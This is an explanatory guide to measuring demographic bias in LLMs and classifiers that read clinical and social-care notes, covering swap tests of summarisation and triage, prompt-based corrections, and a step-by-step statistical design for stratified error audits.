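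Rickman used a swap test to find out whether LLMs summarise the same care needs differently for men and women. He started with the pen portraits that London social workers wrote about 3,046 older people and kept those of 200 to 500 words. He removed duplicates and texts that would not make sense or would describe a different situation if the person's gender were swapped, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

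Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation in each text and then rewrote it for the other gender. For example, "Mrs Jones is an older lady" became "Mr Jones is an older gentleman". A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. After these checks, 617 pairs remained, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

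Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma's showed the largest differences of the four models. They used more words about physical health, mental health and appearance when describing men. They also described men's needs more directly and played down women's needs more often. BART's and T5's summaries showed some smaller differences.

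Rickman also measured sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. He rejected one popular program because it gave the original texts different scores depending only on the person's gender. Both programs he kept rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. A summary can sound more positive because it leaves out illness, so these scores don't necessarily show a bias in women's favour. The two programs' scores also barely correlated (0.09), so the differences in health words are easier to interpret.

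Suppose a portrait describes an 87-year-old who cannot move around her flat without help. If the summary mentions only "reduced mobility", a social worker who reads it may approve fewer hours of care than she would have after reading the full portrait. A classifier that reads the summary has the same problem. If it detects 90% of the needs stated in a summary, and summaries retain 95% of men's needs but 85% of women's, the combined false negative rates are

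men: 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

women: 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 23.5%.

An audit that used the summaries as its reference standard would report 10% for both and miss the difference. Rickman did not follow any summaries through to a care decision, so the size of the effect on services is unknown.

Llama 3 and Gemma are now old, and the versions he used were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the bias in current models. But they show that two models of about the same age and size can differ greatly on the same records, so a council cannot assume that one summarising tool is fair because another passed the test.

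The test also starts from identical facts and wording. In practice, social workers may already describe men and women differently, and a summary could add to that difference or partly offset it.

### Race and sex in emergency triage

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse assigns a priority from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5 (can wait). Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested whether seven LLMs assigned the same priority when only the patient's race and sex changed. They used about 190 real cases from a public hospital database, each with vital signs, a pain score and a short description of the complaint. They made 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups.

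The table shows the average priority for four of the 12 groups. Lower numbers mean more urgent.

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Significant difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 2.48 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.86 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.02 | Yes |
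| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 | Yes |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 | No |

The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and White men 3.05, a difference of two thirds of a level. In Lee and colleagues' figures, five of the seven models showed a significant difference, and White men had the lowest priority in three, including a tie with Asian men in one. However, Lee and colleagues write that every model showed significant bias and that White men consistently had the lowest priority. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025.

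These gaps run in the opposite direction to most known disparities in health care. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused them by teaching the models to favour some groups, but they did not test this. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that found gaps in a similar direction. Across more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models, patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often received recommendations for urgent care or invasive procedures that their symptoms did not justify. This extra care would have raised the score on the scale that Huang and colleagues used, even though an invasive procedure harms a patient who doesn't need it.

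A swap test also cannot show which of two unequal answers is wrong. Suppose a case averages level 2.4 for one group and level 3 for the other. The first group is seen too soon if the case belongs at level 3, and the second waits too long if it belongs at level 2. Every version in the triage test states a race and a sex, so the test also cannot show which group's priority changed. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues included a neutral version of each of their 100 cases alongside versions with 33 social descriptors. Comparison with a neutral version shows which descriptors change the answer, but not which answer is right.

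### Income and health literacy

Few experiments vary a patient's social class. Wang and colleagues asked seven LLMs which of two 10-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity, adding that all other conditions were equal. When one child came from a low-income household and the other from a high-income one, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions.

This is not clearly an error, because poorer children have higher obesity rates in many countries. The question also prompts the model to name one of the children, which a real case file does not. A better test of a classifier would score each child's record separately and check whether adding "low-income household" changes the score when the record already describes the child's diet, sleep and exercise.

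In *MIRA*, Xu and Yang (2026) turned 60 low-risk medical questions into 4,320 prompts with different clues about how well a person understands health information, and gave them to five LLMs. The models answered every question, but when the prompt suggested low health literacy, their answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. People who struggle with medical language still need to know what to do next, even if a simpler answer may be easier to understand. The questions came from members of the public, so the result may not apply to notes written by staff.

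### Correcting the model with a prompt

Huang and colleagues tried two corrections, each on the model with the largest shift for a given condition. The first was to set the model's reasoning to high or maximum, so that it worked through the case before choosing. This reduced the shift but did not remove it. The benefit shrank with more stigmatizing changes, and it almost disappeared for Gemini on the cirrhosis note.

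Reasoning also narrowed the gaps in the triage experiment. When GPT-4o mini had to reason step by step, its gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a triage level. Claude 3 Sonnet's gap between White men and Black women fell from 0.57 to 0.03. But reasoning did not make triage more accurate overall. In a separate test on US hospital records, adding step-by-step guidelines lowered agreement with the nurses' decisions from 56.8% to 51.0%, though some of that drop may not be lost accuracy, because nurses can be wrong too. Equal treatment of groups and correct triage are separate goals, so a hospital would need to check both.

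The second correction was self-rewriting. Huang and colleagues gave the model a prompt that defined doubt, blame and maligning, and instructed it to rewrite the note in neutral language without dropping or adding clinical facts. The same model then made its decision from the rewritten note. This worked less well than reasoning, and neither method improved the attitude scores much. They conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatizing language even though it influences them.

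They did not test recognition separately, and other evidence makes this explanation uncertain. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) reports that LLMs show promise at identifying such language, but their performance depends heavily on model size, temperature, prompt and note type. Some models may therefore have missed the phrases, and others might have found them with a different prompt.

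The rewriting could also have failed because the stigmatizing notes lacked facts that the neutral notes contained. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient had trouble getting to an appointment because he has to push his wheelchair three blocks uphill from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note mentions the three blocks but does not connect them to the appointment, which it says he "no-showed". A model that follows the instruction to add nothing cannot restore the explanation or determine that "frequently overuses" should be "sometimes requires more". To distinguish this problem from a failure to spot loaded words, a researcher could ask clinicians to rewrite the stigmatizing notes under the same rules. If the models' decisions still differed from those based on the original neutral notes, the cause would be lost or altered facts.

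Prompts also had a limited effect on health literacy. When Xu and Yang added medical guidance to the prompt, most models left out less, but the largest reductions in oversimplified answers were about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, advise clinicians to proofread LLM-generated text for stigmatizing language before using it with patients. Proofreading can catch a loaded word in the output, but it cannot show a clinician that a word in the input led the model to recommend continuing the current plan.

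### From test notes to real caseloads

A paired experiment can establish that a change in a note caused a change in a model's output. The effect on a whole group also depends on how often the wording appears in that group's notes. If a phrase appears in a share p_A of notes about group A and p_B of notes about group B, and it changes the decision in a share e of the notes that contain it, the resulting gap is

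(p_A − p_B) × e.

In the study of 13 million notes, the share of notes with phrases that undermine credibility differed between Black and White patients by only about two per thousand. Even if every such phrase changed a decision, the gap in decisions based on single notes would be about 0.2 percentage points.

The gap could be much larger for a model that reads a patient's whole file. If 0.7% of one group's notes and 0.9% of another's contain such a phrase, and the phrases are spread at random, the chance that a 50-note file contains at least one is 30% in the first group and 36% in the second. The phrases probably cluster in certain patients' files, which would make the gap smaller but the effect on those patients greater. Long files also contain more neutral evidence, and Huang and colleagues tested only short notes, so the effect of one doubting phrase among 50 notes is unknown.

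Hospital data sometimes provide something close to a paired experiment. *Deadly Stigma* uses US electronic records, which prominently display a patient's weight category. Patients just below and just above the cutoff for "obese" have almost the same body mass index, but only those above it have the label. Deaths in hospital rise abruptly at the cutoff, which suggests that a word in the record can affect how clinicians treat patients. This inference is valid only if nothing else changes at the cutoff. A treatment protocol that applied only to patients above it, for example, could also explain the rise in deaths.

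By contrast, *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* found no measurable effect of stigmatizing language in 221 hospital stays at one US centre. Patients had similar rates of starting medication for addiction, leaving against medical advice and returning within 30 days, whether or not their notes contained such language. Most of it was the term "abuse", which is milder than much of the wording in the experiments, and the hospital had a strong addiction service. The sample was also small enough that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the stays had split evenly and 20% of patients in each half had returned, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 11 percentage points.

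## How to design a stratified error audit

A stratified error analysis computes a classifier's error rates separately for each group and compares them. Auditors need it to learn how often the classifier is wrong about real people in each group, which paired experiments do not show. The order of the steps matters because later steps depend on earlier choices.

1. Name the decision that the classifier informs and the error that does the most harm.
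2. Choose the groups.
3. Find a reference standard that does not come from the notes.
4. Fix the threshold that staff use in practice.
5. Compute error rates for each group, with intervals.
6. Check calibration in each group.
7. Examine intersections, such as Black lone mothers.
8. Have readers who do not know anyone's group review the errors.

These steps measure a gap. Finding out whether the notes caused it takes further checks aimed at documentation.

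### The decision and the costly error

The harm from an error depends on what staff do with a flag. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) give three hospital examples in *KAISEN*, an audit procedure they tested on synthetic patient data. If a readmission score decides who gets home nursing visits, a missed patient goes without help, while a false alarm mostly wastes a nurse's time, so they compare false negative rates first. They do the same for sepsis alerts, but at a fixed alarm rate, because a model could otherwise miss fewer cases simply by alerting more often. For scores that predict death in hospital, false alarms are serious too, because they can lead doctors to start end-of-life conversations with a family too early.

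A threshold already implies a view about the two errors. Suppose a missed case does harm C_FN and a false flag does harm C_FP. Flagging someone whose probability of having the condition is p is worthwhile if p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, so the best threshold t satisfies

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t.

The opioid screener's threshold of 0.05 makes sense if missing a patient is 19 times as bad as a false alert, assuming that the probabilities are calibrated and that acting on a flag prevents the harm. Clinicians who find that ratio unreasonable should change the threshold before anyone compares groups.

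Narrowing a gap in error rates may not change what happens to patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. A new version dropped race and added the duration of the fever and any past infections. This narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children and changed the recommendation for 77 of 292 children, but the researchers found no significant change in the expected outcomes of care. The evidence is fairly weak because they valued outcomes by their cost in dollars, and because the change in the outcome gap between groups is three times its reported standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with their p-value of 0.44.

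### Choosing and labelling the groups

Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 24 studies that assessed the fairness of software reading clinical text. Most compared patients by gender or race, and fewer by age. Patients with a mental illness or a disability received little attention, although staff may well describe them differently. Auditors should therefore choose groups from local knowledge rather than habit. An auditor of child protection notes might compare lone mothers with couples, or families in shelters with families in their own homes. She should list the groups before seeing any results, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find a gap by chance.

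Most of the 24 studies did not explain where their group labels came from. When a record holds both self-reported and staff-assigned race, running the audit with each takes little extra work. If a gap appears only with staff-assigned race, that would suggest it depends on how workers perceive people.

Random mistakes in group labels make a real gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose the true false negative rates are 10% and 30% in two groups of equal size, and 10% of people in each have the wrong group label. The measured rates would be 12% and 28%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16.

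*A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) notes that health records often lack reliable information on race. Dropping people whose race is missing is risky because they may differ from everyone else. In one of the child protection models examined in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), children of unknown race stood out most. Auditors should report "unknown" as its own group and, if possible, ask a random sample of those people for their race.

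Another option is to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method developed for US data, uses the rule

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the result for one patient is 70% Black and 30% White, the auditor can count her as 0.7 of a person in one group and 0.3 in the other. The method works poorly if errors depend on where people live. Black patients in mostly White areas get a low probability of being Black, so their errors count mainly towards the White rate.

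Auditors should not infer race from the notes. A model used to do this would tend to assign patients to a group because their notes contain wording typical of that group, which would make any comparison of how the notes affect errors partly circular.

### A reference standard independent of the notes

If annotators take their labels from the notes, an audit counts every unrecorded case as a true negative, as with the 60 missed families in the earlier example. The reference standard has to come from another source, such as a questionnaire that staff give to every patient, a laboratory test, or an assessment by someone who has not read the file.

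A urine test can miss drugs that a patient took weeks ago, and a questionnaire depends on honest answers. If mothers who fear losing their children hide drug use more often than other patients, the questionnaire will be less accurate for them. Two standards with different weaknesses are better than one, because a gap between groups that appears with both the urine test and the questionnaire is unlikely to come from dishonest answers alone.

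Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment, the "oracle test", that helps auditors judge a label. The auditor imagines an oracle that predicts the label perfectly for every person, then considers which concerns remain. An oracle that predicted foster placement would reproduce any unfairness in the agency's decisions, so placement is not an adequate reference standard for maltreatment.

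The auditor also has to keep test cases separate from training cases. Chouldechova and colleagues report that in the first evaluation of the screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the developers split the records at random. This put some siblings from the same referral in different sets, one in training and another in testing. Siblings usually have the same placement outcome, so the model looked more accurate than it was. The researchers later split the data so that no child or referral appeared in both sets.

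### Outcomes known only for investigated cases

Even a good reference standard is of limited use if only some people receive it. Doctors may order a urine test only for patients they suspect, and child protection agencies learn most about the families they investigate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff in Allegheny County closed 52% of reports without an investigation. The developers trained and tested their placement models only on the investigated cases, because nobody knows whether the other cases would have led to placement if investigated.

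Suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals about one group and investigates 500. It finds 100 maltreated children, and the classifier had flagged 80 of them, so the measured false negative rate is 20%. Suppose 25 children in the other 500 referrals were also maltreated. If the classifier flagged all 25, the true rate is 20/125, or 16%. If it flagged none, the true rate is 45/125, or 36%. The range is wider for a group with fewer investigations, so comparing measured rates can mislead even when the reference standard is perfect for every family the agency investigates.

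Following up a random sample of the closed referrals narrows the range. Suppose the agency assesses 100 of the 500 and finds five maltreated children, three of whom the classifier had not flagged. Each sampled child represents five, so an estimated 25 of the 500 were maltreated, 15 of them unflagged. This gives an estimated false negative rate of (20 + 15)/125, or 28%, which is very uncertain because the sample contains only five maltreated children. Follow-up also raises an ethical concern, because an investigation burdens a family that staff had decided to leave alone. Voluntary visits would be gentler, but the families who refuse may be the most important to assess.

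New referrals are a weak substitute for investigation findings. In Allegheny County, 53% of children whose reports staff had screened out had a new referral within two years, but the county concluded that the risk of a new referral was a poor measure of whether a case needed investigation. Referrals also depend on how many teachers, nurses and neighbours are watching a family. An auditor who has no follow-up data should limit her conclusions to investigated cases.

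### The threshold in use

Error rates depend on the threshold for flagging a case, and the gap between groups can change with it. The Allegheny tool at first marked the riskiest 15% of calls for mandatory investigation, and its developers later planned to raise the share to 25%. An audit at 15% would not have measured the gap at 25%.

Some staff see a ranked list instead of a threshold. If a manager works down the list until the day's appointments are full, the auditor should calculate errors at the points where the manager usually stops. If staff can override a flag, the auditor should count errors in both the classifier's output and the final decisions.

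### Differences, ratios and the 0.80 rule

Auditors should report both the difference between two groups' false negative rates and their ratio, along with the counts. The difference is how many more people per hundred the classifier misses in one group, and the ratio is how many times as likely a person in that group is to be missed. Rates of 10% and 20% have a ratio of 2 and differ by 10 percentage points, while rates of 1% and 2% have the same ratio but differ by only one point.

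Many developers apply a cutoff of 0.80 to ratios between groups' rates. The cutoff comes from US hiring guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb and that US courts have not treated it as decisive. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful, and OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed its references to them.

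The statistical problems matter more to an auditor. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer who hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.75 and the second passes with 0.81, although the gap in hiring rates is 0.5 percentage points for the first and 17 for the second. The ratio also ignores sample size. An employer who hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women fails, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the disparity. Even hiring 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women is not conclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

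The rule is particularly unsuited to error audits. In the example of the thousand families, the classifier flagged 22% of group A and 26% of group B, a ratio of 0.85. It therefore passes, even though it missed three times as many affected families in group B. Applying the rule to error rates gives contradictory results. If a classifier misses 10% of cases in one group and 20% in another, it catches 90% and 80%. It fails on the ratio of miss rates (0.50) but passes on the ratio of catch rates (0.89).

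### How many true cases an audit needs

For a false negative rate r measured on n true cases, an approximate 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

With 30 true cases and a 20% miss rate, the margin of error is plus or minus 14 percentage points, which gives a range of 6% to 34%. Only people who have the condition count towards the 30. At the 2.3% prevalence in the Chicago data, an audit needs about 1,300 patients to find 30 opioid cases.

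To plan a comparison, an auditor chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the power, which is the chance of detecting it if it exists. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that for two groups of equal size becomes

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 10% and 20%, the result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 200 true cases per group. At Chicago's prevalence, that requires around 8,700 patients in each group.

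| True false negative rates | True cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,838 |

If the group with the 20% rate has fewer than 126 true cases, the audit cannot reach 80% power, however many cases the other group has. Hospitals with few cases can combine several years of records or work with similar hospitals. The hiring guidelines that *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes suggest similar steps when numbers are too small to be reliable.

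The groups with significant gaps in an audit are not always those with the largest gaps. Roy and colleagues simulated 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping patients, such as by income or housing. The number of diseases with a significant gap correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the sample could detect.

A non-significant gap does not show that a classifier treats groups equally. Singh and colleagues suggest that an organisation auditing its own model might reverse the test, so that the organisation has to demonstrate fairness. If both groups truly have a 10% miss rate and the hospital wants to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points, it needs about 565 true cases per group, by the same formula.

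### Bootstrap intervals

The simple formula works for one rate at a time and assumes that cases are independent. A bootstrap is more flexible. The auditor randomly draws a new sample from the test data, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. She calculates both groups' error rates and the gap between them, repeats the whole process 2,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

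An auditor should sample whole families or patients rather than single records. The Allegheny data contained 76,964 records but only 36,840 referrals, because each child on a referral had a separate record. If 200 maltreated children form 100 sibling pairs whose results correlate at 0.8, they provide about as much information as 111 unrelated children.

The bootstrap fails when the sample contains very few errors. If a classifier misses none of 30 cases, every bootstrap resample also contains no misses, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Yet a true miss rate of 10% would produce this result about one time in 24. An exact binomial interval is better here.

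### Calibration in each group

Calibration matters most where staff see the score itself, because a risk of 30% should mean the same for everyone. The auditor checks it in bands of predicted risk, separately for each group. Roy and colleagues report both the average discrepancy across bands and the largest, since an average can hide one badly wrong band. They do the calculation once with bands of equal width and once with bands of equal numbers of people, because the choice can affect the result.

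Good calibration does not guarantee similar error rates across groups. If 20% of a group has a condition and a model gives every member a risk of 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated for that group but misses every case at a threshold of 25%. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, recalibrating the scores separately for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in 19 of 48 runs, while choosing a separate threshold for each group narrowed it in all 48.

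### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose a group has N members and a share p of them have the condition. A classifier with false negative rate FNR correctly flags

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N

people. If its precision is PPV, the number of false flags is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, is FP divided by the (1 − p) × N people without the condition. Substituting gives the equation in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

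FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are classifiers with no false positives or no true positives.

| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags (20% missed) | 80 | 160 |
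| False flags (precision 70%) | 34 | 69 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 3.8% | 8.6% |

A developer could hold the false positive rate at 3.8% in both groups instead, but precision would then be 70% in one and 84% in the other. Improving the model would not remove this conflict unless its predictions became perfect.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, the court risk score. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed while precision, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, was about equal, the two groups' error rates had to differ. Matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

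An auditor cannot use this result to excuse every gap. Prevalence was 20% in both groups of a thousand families, so the equation allowed equal performance, but the classifier still did worse on group B by all three measures. An auditor also needs to know that a difference in prevalence is real before using the equation to explain a gap. In that example, labels taken from the notes showed a false difference, which could make an unfair gap look unavoidable.

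### Which measure to put first

Since the measures conflict, someone has to rank them, preferably before seeing the results. The case for ranking the false negative rate first is strongest when a flag brings help. Two patients who misuse opioids have the same claim to a consultation, whatever their race, and comparing the false negative rate across racial groups shows whether they have the same chance of getting one. But calculating the rate requires knowing who misuses opioids, including patients whose misuse nobody has identified.

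When a flag burdens a family, there is a better case for prioritizing the false positive rate than precision. A family that has done nothing wrong has a strong interest in not being investigated, and it gains nothing from knowing that flags are equally precise in every group. However, lowering the false positive rate usually means missing more children who need protection, some of them from the same community.

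Precision matters most to the people who act on flags. If 80% of flags are correct for one group and 50% for another, caseworkers may learn to distrust flags about the second group, which could harm families who need help. Equal precision also gives a flag the same meaning for each group. But an agency can have equal precision and still miss far more cases in one group. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be best, because balancing only one error rate can help people without the condition while harming those with it, or the reverse.

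Chouldechova and colleagues note that auditors often treat calibration as the main or only criterion for tools that advise a human. A call screener who sees a score of 18 needs to know that it means the same risk for every child. Calibration is also compatible with a single threshold for everyone. Its main weakness, described above, is that a model can be calibrated and still be useless for one group.

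When no reference standard is credible, auditors can fall back on comparing the share of each group that the classifier flags. The comparison can reveal that a tool sends investigators to one community much more often than another, but not whether the extra visits are mistakes.

For an opioid consultation that patients can refuse, the false negative rate seems the best error rate to start with. The choice is much harder for mandatory child protection investigations, where an audit that reports only one kind of error would leave out the harm done by the other.

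### Intersections and many comparisons

A classifier can perform equally well for Black and White patients overall, and for men and women overall, but badly for Black women. The number of cases in each group falls quickly as an auditor divides them by more characteristics. Four racial groups, three types of insurance and two household types make 24 combinations. If 1,000 true cases were spread evenly, each combination would have about 42, enough to measure a 20% miss rate to within 12 percentage points.

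*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a classifier flags half of all patients but none of the four in one group. That 50-point gap would occur by chance one time in 16. Statistical models can make such estimates more stable by using information from related groups, but they also pull an unusual group's estimate towards the average, which may hide the problem. It is usually better to name a few intersections in advance, report their counts, and read the individual errors in the smallest ones.

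Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues use, limits the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k gaps.

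With p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three gaps pass, but the fourth does not, although its p-value is below 0.05. The stricter Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.01 and keep only the first.

### Blinded review of the errors

People can read the notes to find out whether the staff failed to write something down or the classifier missed it, which an error rate alone can't show. The auditor samples errors from each group, mixes in correct decisions, and removes names and mentions of race. Two readers work separately, without knowing the classifier's output or the reference standard. They record whether the note mentions the condition, how clearly, and whether anything contradicts it. The physicians who guessed race from redacted Boston notes did barely better than chance, so redaction probably hides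 race from human readers fairly well.

Their agreement needs checking too. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the readers agree on 85% of notes and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.63. Low agreement on only one group's notes would suggest that staff write less clearly about that group.

Suppose there are 200 true cases in each group, and the classifier misses 20 in group A and 60 in group B. The readers find no mention of the condition in 10 of group A's missed cases and 45 of group B's. That difference of 35 cases in 200 accounts for 17.5 points of the 20-point gap in miss rates, and misread notes account for the other 2.5. A better classifier would help group B only a little, so the hospital would need to ask patients about drug use more consistently.

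People reading the sampled records will also find cases where the reference standard looks wrong, such as when a record describes a patient's heroin use in detail but the patient denied it on the questionnaire. Correcting the standard only where the classifier disagreed with it would make the classifier look more accurate than it is, so the same rule has to apply to the sampled decisions that matched the standard.

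### Checks aimed at documentation

The most direct check is to compare mention rates among people with the same independently measured condition. Among patients whose questionnaire indicates opioid misuse, the auditor calculates the share in each group whose notes mention it. Among patients without misuse, she calculates the share in each group whose notes wrongly suggest it. A difference between groups in the first share suggests that staff leave out misuse more often for some groups, and a difference in the second suggests that they add unfounded remarks more often. Staff may write more about severe problems, so she should compare patients with similar questionnaire scores. To identify the mentions, she needs human readers or a detector that she has tested in each group, because one detector of stigmatizing language had false positive rates that differed by almost 16 percentage points between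 groups.

Breaking down errors by author, site and note type helps locate a problem. Suppose one hospital misses 10% of cases in both groups and another misses 30% in both. If 80% of group A's cases are at the first hospital and 80% of group B's are at the second, the overall miss rates are 14% and 26%. There is no gap within either hospital, so the remedy is better notes at the second. The audit should still report the unadjusted 12-point gap, because group B's cases are missed more often overall. If a gap remains among notes by the same author, that author may be describing the groups differently or seeing different kinds of patients.

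The length of a person's notes needs a separate check because extra text can raise a score by itself. The auditor can score each person again, using the same number of randomly chosen notes for everyone, and see whether the gap in false positives shrinks. Dropping notes may also remove real evidence, so she should watch the false negative rate.

A group leakage test should compare people with the same true condition. Otherwise, a model might tell the groups apart only because illness is more common in one of them. The auditor should also compare the training labels with the reference standard in each group, because leakage does the most harm when those labels are biased.

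Swap tests and rewording tests detect different problems. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a higher risk to a "Black male, noncompliant" than to an otherwise identical White patient, and suggest training on matched pairs of notes to remove the difference. A model trained this way could still raise the score of every patient whose note contains "noncompliant". Replacing that word with "did not take his tablets" would expose this, but neither test can detect facts missing from the note.

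Finally, the developer can delete suspect terms, retrain the classifier and compare each group's error rates on the same test cases. The terms need to be chosen carefully, because words associated with a group can also carry clinical information. Anadria and colleagues describe a study that removed the words most closely associated with gender, which included "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis" as well as "he" and "she". If the gap between groups does not change, the deleted terms may still have contributed to it, because the retrained classifier may rely on other words that carry the same information.

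| Check | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mention rates | Omitted facts and added remarks | Different wording for the same fact, amount of text, leakage |
| Equal number of notes per person | Effect of the amount of text | Omissions and loaded wording |
| Errors by author, site and note type | Where uneven omissions or remarks arise | Habits that all staff share |
| Group leakage test | Whether the text reveals the group | Whether the classifier uses it |
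| Training labels against the reference standard | Biased labels | Differences in the text |
| Swap test | Use of a stated group | Omissions, wording and indirect clues to the group |
| Rewording test | Response to loaded words or dialect | Omissions, and how often the words occur |
| Retraining without suspect terms | Reliance on those terms | Substitute words and terms not on the list |

An audit that tests the wrong features can miss a problem without warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic that changes features standing in for a patient's group and measures the effect on the model. It gave the right explanation in all 144 simulated cases where they specified those features correctly. When they specified the wrong ones, it recognised none of 48 cases in which the model caused the gap between groups, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. An audit that relies on a list of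 suspect words can fail in the same way if the list is wrong.

An auditor can test her procedure by planting an error. If a classifier relies on mentions of drug use in notes, and the notes mention it for 90% of affected patients in a group, the classifier should miss about 10% of them. Deleting all such mentions from a random fifth of these patients' files should raise that false negative rate to about 28%. If the audit does not detect the change, it would probably not detect the same omissions by staff.

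## Audits of classifiers that read clinical notes

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019), in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, compared the errors of two classifiers by race, sex and insurance type, and their audit is the main evidence on social class. One classifier predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using notes from the same 25,879 Boston stays as the earlier study that divided error gaps into noise, bias and variance. The other predicted which psychiatric patients would return within 30 days, using 4,214 notes about 3,202 patients at a New England hospital.

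The reference standards were recorded deaths and readmissions. Death is about as reliable a standard as an auditor can get. Readmission is a weaker standard for relapse, since a patient can relapse without being readmitted.

Both classifiers were logistic regressions on the 5,000 most common words. The researchers trained each one on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

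| Comparison | Death in intensive care | Psychiatric readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | More errors for women | More errors for women, but not significant |
| Insurance | More errors for publicly insured patients | More errors for privately insured patients |
| Race | Gaps in the earlier study | Most errors for Black patients, but not significant |

The article plots the error rates with 95% intervals but does not list the values. The intervals probably reflect variation between the 50 splits. If so, they are too narrow, because every split reuses the same patients.

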